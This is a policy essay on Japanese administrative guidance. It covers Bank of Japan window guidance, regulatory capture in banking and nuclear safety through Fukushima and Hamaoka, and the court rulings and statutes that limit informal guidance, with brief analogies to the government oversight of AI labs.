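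The city banks' compliance does not prove that the policy reduced total credit in the economy. Horiuchi (1977), in *Effectiveness of "Lending Window Operations" as a Restrictive Monetary Policy Measure*, challenged the common view that the policy had this effect. *Japanese Corporate Investment and Bank of Japan Guidance of Commercial Bank Lending* (Hoshi, Scharfstein and Singleton, 1993) sets out his argument. If the ceilings apply only to city banks, these banks lend less and so need to borrow less from other banks, which lowers the interest rate on loans between banks. Regional banks, which have no ceiling, then earn less by lending to city banks, so they lend more to companies. In Horiuchi's model, this continues until the regional banks have replaced all the lending that the city banks cut.

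Other economists replied that the replacement would be incomplete. One argument was that banks hold more idle reserves when the interbank rate is low, so some of the money never reaches companies. Another was that the central bank tended to lend less when the interbank rate fell.

The early tests gave conflicting results. Hugh Patrick measured how far city banks' lending exceeded the central bank's forecast, as a percentage of the excess that was expected. The figure fell from 153 per cent in the year before the credit squeeze of 1957–58 to 83 per cent during it, and he concluded that guidance worked very well. But his test covered only the banks under guidance, so it could not detect new lending by other institutions. Horiuchi examined lending by all private financial institutions from 1963 to 1975 and found that it did not grow significantly more slowly in the three periods of tight guidance.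 Rhodes and Yoshino later rejected the idea that other lenders had simply replaced the city banks, particularly in the early years, when financial regulation left companies few alternatives.

Hoshi and colleagues studied investment as well as lending. They measured the share of industrial loans that came from institutions under guidance, using quarterly data from 1971 to 1989. When this share fell, growth in the country's capital stock tended to slow afterwards, even allowing for changes in the interbank rate. They also compared 103 manufacturers that belonged to *keiretsu* (groups of companies centred on a large bank) with 23 independent ones. During the tight guidance of 1979–80, an independent firm whose cash flow fell by 100 yen cut investment by about 76 yen, compared with 30 yen in other years. Group firms made no measurable cut, presumably because their banks and insurers still lent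 to them.

This suggests that window guidance did restrict credit, but mostly for firms without close ties to a bank. A serious weakness in the evidence is that the central bank raised its own lending rate by 5.5 percentage points over the same period, so the effects of guidance are hard to separate from those of higher interest rates. The difference between the two kinds of firm was also larger in the financial year that ended in March 1979, when strict guidance had been in force for only three months, than in the following year. Hoshi and colleagues acknowledge that this casts some doubt on their explanation.

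Borrowers and lenders found several ways around the ceilings. Companies borrowed from insurers, which were not under guidance, and insurers' lending grew rapidly in late 1979 and early 1980 as bank lending slowed. Rhodes and Yoshino report that banks set up housing loan companies called *jusen*, partly to escape guidance. Banks also moved loans off their books at the end of each quarter, when the central bank checked them. According to Hoshi and colleagues, the largest city banks were each hiding about a trillion yen of loans in this way around 1990. Compliance figures from those years therefore probably overstate how closely banks followed the guidance.

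The government's own reforms did even more to weaken the policy. Until the 1980s most Japanese companies could not raise money by issuing bonds. Once the finance ministry relaxed the rules, large firms could issue bonds when a bank was reluctant to lend, and the share of corporate debt held by banks and insurers fell from 97 per cent in 1970 to 60 per cent in 1990. The Bank of Japan announced the end of window guidance in June 1991.

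### Industrial support and growth across sectors

Case studies can't show whether the Japanese government generally steered industry well. *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (Beason and Weinstein, 1993) addresses this question by comparing economic performance across sectors with government support such as cheap loans, subsidies, tax relief and protection from imports. Many people at the time believed officials had used these tools to move resources out of stagnating industries and into promising ones.

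Beason and Weinstein found instead that a disproportionate amount of support went to slow-growing sectors and to those with decreasing returns to scale, where doubling all inputs less than doubles output. They found no evidence that the support raised productivity. This is strong evidence that Japanese officials did not consistently pick winners, but weaker evidence that the support had no effect, because governments often help industries that are already in trouble, and these might have done worse without it.

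The study also provides little evidence about guidance itself. Economists can compare subsidies and tariffs across sectors because both can be measured in figures, but a request made in a meeting leaves no such figure. Growth and productivity are also the wrong measures for many requests. If guidance persuaded a steelworks to buy expensive low-sulphur oil, its success would appear in such data only as higher costs. But the pattern of support may help to explain where guidance was strong. A ministry has most to withhold from an industry that depends on its help, so if the help went mainly to weak industries, officials probably had least influence over firms in strong ones, such as Honda.

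### When guidance works

The table compares the main cases on the conditions that seem to have mattered. These conditions are best treated as hypotheses, because it is easy to find conditions that fit a few cases in hindsight.

| Case | Firms | What officials could measure | Public pressure | Cost of complying | Could outsiders defeat the purpose? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur in Yokohama and Kitakyushu | Few large plants | Fuel, emissions and air quality | Strong | Sometimes high | No | Large improvement |
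| Sulphur in Yokkaichi before 1972 | Few large plants | Emissions and air quality | Weak | High | No | Little action beyond taller smokestacks |
| Car industry plan | Few, plus a determined entrant | Mergers and entry | None evident | Loss of independence or of a market | Yes | Mostly failed |
| Window guidance in the 1960s | Few large banks | Reported loans | None evident | Moderate | Partly | Close compliance, disputed effect on credit |
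| Window guidance around 1990 | Few large banks | Reported loans, with some hidden | None evident | Higher, as rivals took customers | Yes | Weaker compliance and effect |

Guidance works better when there are few firms, because officials can negotiate with each of them or with one that leads the rest. In Kitakyushu, the city needed to bargain only with the Yahata steelworks, which then persuaded the others. *Political Economy of Voluntary Approaches*, by Arimura, Kaneko and colleagues, reaches the same conclusion from later cases. For example, operators of Japan's high-speed trains limit their speed mainly to meet noise standards that do not legally bind them. Similar approaches failed in fishing and packaging recycling, which have many more participants. Osaka succeeded with hundreds of small factories, but by 1975 it had 192 people working on pollution control.

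Guidance also works better when officials can measure the conduct itself. The sulphur content of a fuel is easy to test, and air monitors gave Kitakyushu a second source of information, which the factories did not control. The Bank of Japan relied on the banks' own quarter-end figures, and the banks learned to arrange their books for that date.

Guidance fell short in Yokkaichi despite few firms and good measurements. Local people there were politically conservative and seldom protested. In Kitakyushu, women's groups studied the pollution, made a film about it and petitioned the city, although companies threatened to transfer their husbands. Pollution then dominated the 1971 election for mayor. Local firms accepted stricter demands from the conservative incumbent because they feared that a left-wing successor would impose something worse. Public pressure therefore gave the city leverage it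 lacked in law. Welch and Hibiki (2003) also name citizen pressure among the causes of Kitakyushu's success, along with the city's regulatory power and other resources it could offer or withhold.

Firms comply more readily when they lose little by it, but the factory that gave up half its profits shows that they sometimes comply even when they lose a lot. Compliance depends on how much a firm would lose by complying compared with refusing. Yokohama could ask a great deal of the power company because the company would otherwise have lost its site. MITI had no comparable leverage over Honda.

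Whether outsiders can defeat a request depends on its purpose. If one factory in Yokohama burned cleaner coal, the city's air improved even if a competitor in another region kept polluting. But a single entrant was enough to frustrate MITI's plan for fewer car makers, and when the Bank of Japan wanted less credit, an insurer could lend what the banks withheld. In this respect, testing a lab's model before release resembles the Yokohama case, while asking labs to delay more capable models is closer to the car plan.

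## Regulatory capture in Japanese banking and nuclear safety

The cities that cleaned up their air could measure pollution themselves, and their voters were angry about it. Japan's bank supervisors and nuclear regulators depended much more on what firms told them, and the public rarely saw what the two sides agreed. In both fields, officials often ended up protecting the firms they oversaw, which is known as regulatory capture.

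### How guidance makes capture easier

Capture can happen under any kind of regulation, even a detailed statute, but guidance makes it easier. An official who can't compel a firm needs its consent, and usually needs its data and engineers to work out what to ask for. If the firm says a measure is impractical, the official may have no way to check. If the official insists, the firm could openly refuse, which would embarrass the ministry. After enough of these negotiations, officials learn to ask only for what firms will accept.

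Outsiders can do little to correct this. Competitors and journalists can see when a ministry relaxes a published rule, but not when it privately accepts less from one bank than from another. The secrecy of the American framework for testing AI models creates the same problem. Private approval also ties the official to the firm, because a ministry that has let a bank hide its losses can't expose the bank later without revealing its own role.

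Officials may also hope to work for the firms one day. Under the Japanese practice of *amakudari* ("descent from heaven"), retiring officials take posts in firms or bodies their ministry oversaw. Ministries traditionally expected senior officials to leave in their fifties and helped them find these posts, so an official who antagonized an industry could damage colleagues' prospects as well as his own. In May 2011 the economy ministry counted 68 former officials who had joined power companies as executives or advisers over the previous fifty years.

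Economists have mostly studied amakudari in banks, and their results conflict. In a 2001 study of regional banks, Akiyoshi Horiuchi and Katsutoshi Shimizu found that those with retired finance ministry officials on their boards tended to have less capital and more bad loans. They concluded that the practice had weakened supervision. *Monitoring the Monitors*, a study of retired officials from the finance ministry and the Bank of Japan, supports a more favourable view. It found that these retirees tended to join banks that were already unprofitable, as one would expect if the authorities were sending them to monitor the banks, and that their appointments had some positive effect.

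The second result makes the first harder to interpret. If officials take jobs at weak banks, those banks will have more bad loans than others even if the officials do nothing wrong. But comparisons between banks can also miss capture. If officials regulate the whole industry leniently because any bank might hire them, the banks that did hire them will look no worse than the rest. The statistics therefore don't show how much harm amakudari did.

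### The Finance Ministry and the weak banks

For most of the postwar period, the Ministry of Finance ran a "convoy system" in which every bank moved at the speed of the slowest. The ministry controlled where banks opened branches and capped the interest they could pay depositors. When a bank got into trouble, officials asked a stronger one to take it over. In 1986, for example, Sumitomo Bank absorbed the failing Heiwa Sogo Bank and gained its many branches around Tokyo. The system kept depositors safe and worked well enough while the economy grew quickly. But it also made the ministry responsible for any bank failure, which gave officials a reason to conceal trouble.

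The ministry also supervised the securities firms. In June 1991 the press revealed that the largest of them had secretly compensated favoured clients, mainly big companies and institutions, for investment losses. The payments totalled well over 100 billion yen, while small investors bore their own losses. The law at the time forbade brokers to promise compensation in advance, but not to pay it afterwards. The ministry had tried to close this gap through guidance, telling the firms in December 1989 to stop such payments and to close the loosely controlled accounts in which they managed companies' money. Some clients refused to close their accounts until their losses were covered, so the brokers kept paying.

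Nomura's president then told shareholders that the ministry had approved the compensation, which the ministry denied. Because the two sides had dealt with each other informally, outsiders could not easily tell who was right. The Diet banned compensation by statute later that year, and a new securities watchdog began work in 1992, although it was part of the ministry.

The *jusen*, housing loan companies that banks had founded, did more damage. Former finance ministry officials ran several of them. In March 1990, with land prices near their peak, the ministry asked banks not to let their property lending grow faster than their total lending. The request did not stop farm cooperatives from lending to the jusen, which lent the money to property developers. When land prices fell, the developers could not repay. In February 1993 the finance and agriculture ministries signed a private memorandum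 that left the founding banks to support the jusen and shielded the cooperatives from further losses.

The memorandum postponed the problem while the losses grew. By 1995 officials estimated that the seven jusen had lost more than 6 trillion yen, and the government spent 685 billion yen to close them. Voters were furious, and many learned only then what the two ministries had agreed.

Capture only partly explains the delay. Many officials sincerely expected land prices to recover, and politicians did not want to bankrupt farm cooperatives. Guidance mainly made the delay easier to hide. American regulators had also let insolvent savings banks stay open in the 1980s, under much more detailed statutes.

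In January 1998 prosecutors arrested two of the ministry's bank inspectors on suspicion of accepting lavish entertainment from banks in return for favours such as advance notice of inspections. Reforms already under way took effect that year. From April a bank's capital ratio, its capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets, determined what the supervisor should do. If the ratio of a bank that operated internationally fell below 8 per cent, the supervisor would order the bank to produce an improvement plan. Below 4 per cent the order would be stricter, and below zero the supervisor could suspend the bank's business. In June a new Financial Supervisory Agency took over the inspection and supervision of banks.

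The new rule made leniency easier to see, but it relied on the banks' own accounts. The Long-Term Credit Bank reported a capital ratio above 10 per cent in March 1998. In October the government nationalized it, and inspectors found it insolvent.

### Voluntary measures against severe accidents

Nuclear safety had a stronger legal basis from the start. An operator needed a licence to build a reactor and had to pass regular state inspections. But the law covered only accidents the plant was designed to withstand. It did not require preparations for a severe accident, in which the plant's defences fail and the reactor core is badly damaged.

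In May 1992 the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government advisory body, concluded that existing regulation already made severe accidents extremely unlikely, but it encouraged operators to prepare for them voluntarily. In July MITI, which then regulated nuclear plants, asked the operators to calculate how likely various chains of failures were to damage each reactor's core, and then to plan measures to prevent such damage or limit its consequences. The operators submitted plans in 1994, the ministry reviewed them, and the work was complete by about 2002.

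Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) did what the ministry asked. At Fukushima Daiichi, it connected the fire-protection pipes to the reactors so that workers could pump in water if the normal systems failed. It also added stronger vents to release pressure from the containment (the steel and concrete structure around the reactor) and cables that let one reactor draw power from its neighbour. These were real improvements, and workers tried to use several of them in March 2011.

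The calculations behind these measures covered breakdowns and human errors inside the plant but left out earthquakes and tsunamis. The cables could supply a reactor only if its neighbour still had power. In March 2011 the earthquake cut off the plant's normal power supply, and the tsunami then disabled the emergency supply of four neighbouring reactors at once. Workers had trouble opening the vents because the valves needed electricity and compressed air.

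*10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (International House of Japan, 2026) contrasts two ways of regulating. In the "homework" style, the regulator sets tasks and regards a plant as safe once the operator has completed them. In the other, which the review associates with American rules, the regulator sets an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and the operator must find a way to meet it. TEPCO had completed its assigned tasks by 2002, but they did not cover the most important danger.

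Operators also helped decide what the regulator would leave out. In 1992 a working group of the Nuclear Safety Commission was considering whether plants should be able to survive a long loss of all AC power. Documents released twenty years later show that the group asked utilities to draft the justification for assuming that any such loss would be short. It made sense to consult the utilities because they knew a great deal about the reliability of their power supplies, but they would also have had to pay for a stricter standard.

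### The falsified inspection records

Nuclear regulators also depended on operators for information about the condition of the plants. Between scheduled state inspections, utilities checked much of their equipment themselves. In July 2000 a man who had done inspection work for General Electric wrote to MITI about the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi. He said that in 1989 he had to sign an inspection report that omitted six cracks in the steam dryer, which removes water droplets from steam before it reaches the turbine. He said the cracks were bad enough that the dryer needed replacing.

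The ministry had the legal power to demand a report, but according to TEPCO, it telephoned the company the next day and asked for a voluntary investigation. TEPCO replied a day later that its files showed three cracks and that it had reported the two that seemed serious enough. The ministry then suggested that TEPCO ask General Electric's subsidiary for its records, but the subsidiary said it no longer had them. Inspectors visited the plant in September but did not find the alleged problems.

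In December the ministry told TEPCO it would treat the letter as a report under the reactor law's whistleblowing procedure, but that the investigation would remain voluntary. TEPCO did not give its formal answer about the dryer until August 2001. It said the staff member in charge in 1989 could not remember how many cracks there had been.

The investigation made progress only after the regulator questioned General Electric directly. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which had taken over from MITI in January 2001, decided to do so that October, even though it accepted TEPCO's explanation. General Electric found a copy of the 1989 report in its files but was bound by confidentiality, so it asked TEPCO for permission to hand the report over. By May 2002 General Electric had identified 24 more suspicious cases. On 29 August, more than two years after the letter, the agency and TEPCO announced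 29 cases in all.

TEPCO found improper conduct in 16 of the cases. According to its table of the cases, it painted four clamps black to hide a repair from inspectors, and used a metal plate to hide cracks in a core shroud, the steel cylinder that surrounds the fuel. At several reactors, the English inspection report mentioned cracks but the Japanese one did not. When the ministry's inspectors came to check one reactor after an anonymous tip in 1998, TEPCO had the references to cracks deleted from the records before the inspectors read them.

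According to a 2002 chronology from Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, the company explained that maintenance staff wanted to finish inspections on schedule and get the reactors generating again. They had come to believe that they did not need to report faults that did not affect safety. The agency agreed that the faults posed no immediate danger. But this left the company to judge which faults were serious, and the regulator could not check its judgement about cracks it had not reported.

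The legal status of each duty affected what the government could do about a breach. The agency thought that six of the 29 cases might have breached legal duties to maintain equipment or keep records. In five others, TEPCO might have omitted or falsified reports that the government had requested through guidance. The ministry responded to the affair with a stern warning and stricter inspections. In October, TEPCO admitted that in 1991 and 1992 it had pumped compressed air into a containment to pass a state leak test. The law required this test, which had not prevented the deception but allowed the ministry to impose a much heavier penalty, and it decided to shut the reactor for a year.

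The regulator treated the whistleblower badly. The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002) reported, citing unnamed sources, that in December 2000 officials had given TEPCO documents containing his name and signature. He had asked in August to remain anonymous, although in November he agreed that those involved could know who he was. A committee appointed by the minister still called the disclosure highly improper, because TEPCO did not need such details to investigate. It also criticized officials for not contacting him directly early on and not using their legal powers sooner. According to the American anti-nuclear group NIRS, the regulator attributed the delay partly to not knowing whether it had the right to investigate.

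TEPCO's chairman and president resigned. An advisory panel proposed that the law require operators to inspect their own equipment and keep the records, and that it impose heavier penalties for organized deception. The Diet soon made these inspections a legal duty, but preparation for severe accidents remained voluntary.

### What the Diet's commission concluded

After the accident of March 2011, the Diet set up an independent commission with the power to demand documents. In its July 2012 report, the commission called the disaster "manmade", blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and concluded that the operators had captured the regulators.

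According to the commission, the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the ground at Fukushima Daiichi could cut off all power. The agency neither ordered improvements nor made the danger public. The utilities' federation had lobbied against binding rules on severe accidents because it feared they would force changes to existing reactors and help residents who were suing to close them. Officials also worried that a new requirement would imply that plants they had already approved were not safe enough.

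TEPCO also withheld a tsunami estimate from the agency. In 2008 its staff calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the main buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level. TEPCO did not give the agency this figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck.

The commission attributed the capture partly to the regulators' lack of expertise. Officials changed jobs every few years, while the operators' engineers spent whole careers on reactors. The agency also belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Political ties may also have discouraged strict regulation. The Japan Times reported that at least 87 per cent of executives at nine utilities gave money to the governing party in 2001, in amounts that depended on their rank. TEPCO said its directors had donated as individuals.

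Making severe accident measures compulsory in 1992 would not have removed any of these causes. The government had approved the plant's original tsunami protection in a statutory licence review, and that protection failed too. The same officials, relying on the same engineers, might well have written a weak rule. But a published rule would have let outside experts see that it omitted tsunamis, and a later regulator could have tightened it without the operators' consent.

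### Hamaoka, May 2011

Before Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Chubu Electric to shut down the Hamaoka nuclear plant, the nuclear agency had checked the plant's emergency measures and found "no problems". Kan bypassed the regulator and asked for something it had not thought necessary. Guidance can therefore also work against capture if it comes from someone outside the relationship between regulator and firm.

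The main reason Kan gave was that government seismologists had estimated an 87 per cent chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 in the region within thirty years. His request covered every reactor, but the company had decided in 2008 to decommission the two oldest. In practice he was asking it to stop units 4 and 5 and not to restart unit 3, which was already offline for inspection. Shutdown began on 13 May, according to the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC. The company had already announced plans for a 12-metre seawall and for extra diesel generators on higher ground, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

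The conditions for restarting were unclear. Kan had spoken of defences against the expected earthquake, but his industry minister's letter to Chubu mentioned only tsunamis. When a reporter asked whether Chubu could restart once it had finished the work it had announced, the government's spokesman, Yukio Edano, said only that the government would have to check again at that point whether the plant was safe (*Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary*, Prime Minister of Japan and His Cabinet, 2011). Chubu had the industry minister's assurance about restarting, but no court could hold a later government to it.

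Business leaders objected to the procedure. The head of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, complained that the decision had come without warning and that the reasoning was a "black box". Others said that the government was restricting a company's business without any legal basis. The government had not told residents near the plant of the plan in advance, and Edano defended this by saying that such a serious decision should not leak through unofficial channels. The company asked for help with its extra costs, but it had no statutory right to compensation and could only negotiate.

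The journalist Yoshiko Sakurai questioned the earthquake estimate. An official list from January 2011 gave Hamaoka an 84 per cent chance of very strong shaking within thirty years and Fukushima Daiichi 0.0 per cent. Because the Fukushima figure had proved so misleading, she argued, the government could not assume that other plants were safe. Yet Kan told reporters on 10 May that the forecasts for other plants were less urgent, according to *Press Conference by Prime Minister Naoto Kan* (Prime Minister of Japan and His Cabinet, 2011). Her argument is a good reason to examine the other plants too, but a weak reason to keep Hamaoka running, because a forecast that underestimates some risks may still be right about a high one.

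The shutdown also reduced the danger more slowly than the public may have expected. Edano acknowledged that the risk was little different immediately afterward, because nuclear fuel stays hot and needs cooling. The benefit would grow over a year or two, while Chubu built the seawall.

Hamaoka has not operated since, but this is weak evidence that Kan's request had lasting power, because new legislation soon gave the government a legal basis for keeping reactors shut.

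### The legal duties that replaced voluntary measures

In June 2012 the Diet amended the reactor law to require operators to prepare for severe accidents. The amendment also allowed the regulator to apply new standards to existing reactors and to stop any that did not meet them. Until then the government had usually had to persuade operators to improve plants it had already licensed. In September the Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced the agency and the Nuclear Safety Commission. It is independent of the economy ministry, and the law restricts its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power.

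The authority's detailed standards took effect in July 2013. Operators must assess larger earthquakes and tsunamis, and be able to cool the reactors and limit radioactive releases even if all normal power supplies fail. This requires, for example, mobile pumps and generators and an emergency control centre that can withstand an earthquake. Operators also had a fixed deadline to build backup control facilities for use after a terrorist attack. When Kyushu Electric fell behind on these at its Sendai plant, the authority refused to extend the deadline, and the company had to stop a reactor in March 2020.

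Legal duties did not end the regulator's dependence on operators' data. To restart Hamaoka, Chubu had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might experience. Chubu told the authority that it had generated 20 sets of seismic waves at random and chosen one close to the average, and the authority broadly accepted the resulting estimate in 2023. But according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026), Chubu had asked a contractor to pick favourable data from more than a thousand sets. A lower estimate could make the plant cheaper and quicker to reinforce.

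As in 2000, the authority learned of the problem from a whistleblower, who contacted it in February 2025. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* reported that this time the authority kept the case quiet to protect the person. It began questioning Chubu in May, and the company confirmed the fraud in December. In January 2026, the authority's chairman said the safety review would have to start again or might end in rejection, according to Newsday. Chubu can't restart the reactors without the authority's approval. The authority's secretariat later found that after the questioning began, Chubu had rewritten data in 69 of the 225 sets under investigation.

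## How Japanese courts and statutes limit guidance

After the Fukushima accident, the Diet turned requests about severe accidents into legal duties, but officials in most other fields kept using guidance. A firm that thinks a request goes too far can invoke a series of Supreme Court decisions beginning in 1985 and the rules on guidance in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1993. These mainly protect firms that refuse openly, and few firms are willing to do that when they depend on a ministry's goodwill.

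### Why guidance is hard to challenge

A firm normally can't bring a revocation suit against guidance, because these suits can only challenge a "disposition", which is an act that directly changes someone's rights or duties. The Supreme Court settled that definition in 1964, in a dispute over a Tokyo waste facility, and courts long applied it strictly. *Judicial Governance Through Resolution of Legal Disputes* (Kadomatsu 2009) lists other acts that courts have excluded, including zoning decisions, ministry circulars and shooting exercises at military bases.

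The restriction of judicial review to formal "administrative acts" is older than Japan's present constitution. Dziubla (1985), in *The Impotent Sword of Japanese Justice*, traces it to German law and to Japan's pre-war Administrative Court. That court disappeared after the Second World War, but the ordinary courts kept the restriction. Dziubla argues that it delayed lawsuits until officials had gone so far that judges were unwilling to undo the result. With guidance the delay can be permanent, because if the firm complies, the ministry never needs to issue an order that a court could revoke.

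A 2004 reform encouraged another kind of suit, in which a court confirms the legal position between a citizen and the state. Japanese citizens living abroad used one to establish their right to vote in national elections. Such suits are less useful against guidance, because a firm would be asking the court to confirm that it has no duty to comply, which the ministry already accepts.

A claim for damages is more practical. Under the State Redress Act, the state or a local government is liable if an official deliberately or negligently causes a loss by exercising public authority unlawfully. Courts count guidance as an exercise of public authority for this purpose, so the firm does not have to identify a disposition. It must still show that officials acted unlawfully, which is difficult if it appeared to agree to the guidance. Any compensation also comes years later, and the firm may have changed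 its plans long before then.

### Shinagawa, 1985: how long officials may wait

In October 1972 a company applied to build an apartment block in Tokyo's Shinagawa ward. Officials had to approve any plan that met the building code, and the law normally gave them 21 days to decide. But neighbours objected that the building would block their sunlight, so the officials asked the company to settle with them and held back the permit in the meantime. The company met the neighbours more than ten times.

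In February 1973 the metropolitan government announced stricter height limits. It asked developers to redesign buildings still waiting for permits, and said it would issue no permit until they had settled with their neighbours. On 1 March the company petitioned the building review board to make the officials decide. It then paid the neighbours, received its permit on 2 April, and sued Tokyo for the cost of the delay.

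The Supreme Court held that the officials could lawfully wait while the company was cooperating voluntarily and a settlement was still possible. Waiting became unlawful once the company had sincerely and clearly refused, which it did by petitioning the board. The company could therefore recover its losses for only about one of the five months it had waited.

The Court added an exception that lets officials keep withholding a permit after an applicant clearly refuses to follow the guidance, if that refusal would offend society's shared sense of justice. Courts decide this by weighing the harm to the applicant against the public need for the guidance. Nakagawa connects the exception to a 1984 judgment about an oil cartel, in which the Court accepted that guidance might excuse otherwise unlawful conduct in an emergency. As of 1998, he knew of no case in which a court had excused anyone on such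 grounds.

The test makes the applicant responsible for ending the negotiation. A company that keeps attending meetings for fear of refusing looks the same to a court as one that hopes for a settlement. Officials can also gain considerable leverage from a lawful delay, because interest on the applicant's building loan keeps accumulating.

### The Musashino cases, 1989 and 1993

Musashino, a city on the edge of Tokyo, was growing so quickly that it struggled to pay for schools and parks. In 1971 it adopted a "guidance outline" for residential developers, in which it asked them to obtain their neighbours' consent and pay the city a contribution calculated by a formula. National statutes left the city little room to impose such duties by ordinance, so it presented them as requests. But it also stated in the outline that it might withhold water and sewerage from developers who did not cooperate.

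One developer built apartments without following the outline, and the city refused to accept its application for water. The Water Supply Act makes it a crime to refuse water without a justifiable reason, and prosecutors charged the mayor. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction and 100,000 yen fine. The developer had made clear that it would not follow the outline, and the Court held that the city's wish to make it comply did not justify refusing water.

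The fine was small, but officials are rarely punished personally for enforcing guidance. The mayor could be punished only because he had withheld a service that another statute required the city to supply. An official who threatens to withhold something discretionary, such as a subsidy or a government contract, runs no similar risk.

In the 1993 case, a developer asked the city to reduce or postpone a contribution of about 15 million yen. Officials refused, and the developer paid and later sued. The Supreme Court held that the city had acted unlawfully because the payment was not truly voluntary. The city had threatened in its outline to cut off water and had already done so to someone else, and its officials had treated the sum as fixed. A firm that complies with guidance can therefore still win damages, but it helps if the threat was in writing and the city had recently carried it out.

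The Court was stricter with Musashino in 1993 than it had been with Tokyo in the Shinagawa case. In Shinagawa it implied that a developer owed society some effort to cooperate, but it mentioned no such obligation in Musashino. Nakagawa attributes the difference to the purpose of the guidance. Officials in Shinagawa were trying to settle an actual conflict between private parties and left the terms to them, whereas Musashino had written its own standard without authority from any legislature and was asking developers to pay. On this reading, a ministry that devised its own safety tests for AI models would have to leave labs entirely free to decline them, unless it could point to an emergency.

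### The hospital cases of 2005

In March 1997 an applicant applied to the governor of Toyama prefecture for a permit to open a hospital in Takaoka. According to the Toyama District Court, the governor recommended in October that the applicant abandon the plan. The Medical Care Act did not allow him to refuse a permit merely because the applicant had ignored a recommendation, so he granted it in December.

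According to an appeal ruling on the Courts of Japan website, the permit came with a written warning from the head of the prefecture's health department that a hospital opened against the recommendation would be refused insurance status. Without that status, it could not treat patients under public health insurance. He was relying on a 1987 notice in which the health ministry told governors to treat such a hospital as "markedly unsuitable", which was the statutory ground for refusal.

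The applicant sued to revoke the recommendation. Two courts dismissed the suit, holding that a recommendation was only guidance. Another appeal court had allowed a similar suit from Kumamoto to proceed. On 15 July 2005 the Supreme Court held that the recommendation was a disposition and that the applicant could sue.

The Supreme Court of Japan gave similar reasons that October in a case from Tsuchiura, where the governor had recommended that a planned hospital have 60 beds instead of 308. The Medical Care Act treated the recommendation as guidance and attached no penalty to ignoring it. But a founder who ignored it would, with a considerable degree of certainty, receive insurance status for only 60 beds. Almost no one in Japan uses a hospital without public insurance, so in practice the founder could not provide the other 248. The Court did not think it mattered that the founder could later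 sue over the insurance decision, by which time the founder might already have built the hospital.

Justice Tokiyasu Fujita acknowledged in a separate opinion that the older definition of a disposition, if applied mechanically, would have excluded the recommendation. He thought that definition assumed a simple kind of government, in which officials apply a statute to a citizen through a single formal act. Modern officials combine requests, permits and benefits into one mechanism, which can give a request an effect it would not have alone.

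Fujita also pointed out that allowing founders to bring revocation suits against recommendations has a drawback for them. They must sue before a deadline, and once it passes, they can't argue that the recommendation was illegal when they challenge the later refusal of insurance status. He suggested that courts could make allowances for people who had a good reason for missing the deadline.

Applicants who were allowed to sue did not always win. The Toyama District Court revoked the Takaoka recommendation when the case returned to it, but the Takamatsu District Court rejected a medical corporation's claim, which the Supreme Court had also allowed to proceed. Nearly eight years passed between the Takaoka recommendation and the Supreme Court's decision that the applicant could challenge it.

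The 2005 decisions are also limited because they cover only cases in which retaliation is almost certain and would be ruinous. A firm may comply when retaliation is much less likely, and most guidance works through threats that are too uncertain to meet the Court's standard. The 1987 notice made the consequences of refusing predictable enough to meet that standard, so the standard may even encourage officials to be vague.

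### The rules in the Administrative Procedure Act

Such complicated case law is hard for a company to use in a meeting with officials. The 1993 Act gave national officials a few rules, most of them based on the idea that cooperation must be voluntary. In the English text from Japanese Law Translation, Article 32 requires officials to stay within their agency's duties and to remember that guidance depends "solely" on the recipient's voluntary cooperation. It also forbids them to treat anyone unfavourably for refusing.

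Article 33 turns the main rule from Shinagawa into statute. If an applicant says it will not withdraw or change its application as officials have asked, the officials must not obstruct its rights by continuing the guidance. The article does not include the Court's exception for refusals that offend society's sense of justice.

Under Article 34, officials who cannot use a licensing power, or do not intend to, must not force a firm to comply with guidance by deliberately suggesting that they could use it. The rule is hard to enforce because it depends on what the officials intended. Article 34 does not cover an official who really intends to refuse a licence, although Article 32 would still forbid refusing it as a punishment for not complying.

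Article 35 requires officials to make clear the purpose and content of the guidance and who is responsible for it. If they give it orally, the recipient can ask for a written statement, and officials must provide one unless a special administrative obstacle prevents it. They need not provide one if the recipient can comply on the spot or already has the same request in writing.

An official who mentions a licensing power while giving guidance must also cite the provision that grants it, the conditions for using it, and why the case meets them. Under such a rule, MITI would have struggled to justify its 1965 threat to limit Sumitomo Metals' coal imports over a dispute about steel output.

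When officials plan to make the same request of several firms, Article 36 requires them to write and publish common guidelines first, unless there is a special obstacle. Publication lets outsiders ask why one company received easier terms than another.

The Act contains no penalty for officials who break these rules. A breach can support a claim for damages, but the firm has to go to court and prove its loss.

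In 2014 the Diet added two procedures for people who do not want to sue. Under one of them, Article 36-2, a firm asked to correct a violation of law can object in writing that the request does not meet the statutory conditions. The agency that gave the guidance must then investigate and, if it agrees, stop the guidance. But the firm can use this procedure only if a statute provides for the guidance and the firm had no earlier chance to state its case. The procedure therefore does not cover requests with no statutory basis, where the risk of overreach is greatest.

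Article 36-3 lets anyone who believes that a firm is breaking the law ask the responsible agency to issue an order or give guidance, and the agency must investigate. A neighbour, rival or employee can therefore press an agency that has grown too close to the firms it oversees. The procedure requires a violation of law and a statute that provides for the order or guidance, so it would not have helped someone who wanted TEPCO to add tsunamis to its voluntary accident plans.

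### What the Act leaves out

The largest exemption covers guidance by local governments. The Shinagawa, Musashino and hospital cases all concerned local officials, so the Act's rules on guidance would not have applied to any of them. Under Article 46, local governments are expected to adopt suitable measures of their own, and most have passed ordinances with similar rules.

The rules also do not apply to guidance whose direct purpose is to collect information that officials need for their duties. This exemption would probably cover a ministry's request that an AI lab report security incidents, and the ministry could argue that it also covers a request to test an unreleased model. Where the exemption applies, the lab would have no right under the Act to a written statement and no protection under Article 32 if it refused. The rules would apply to a request to delay a release, because it seeks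 a change in the lab's conduct.

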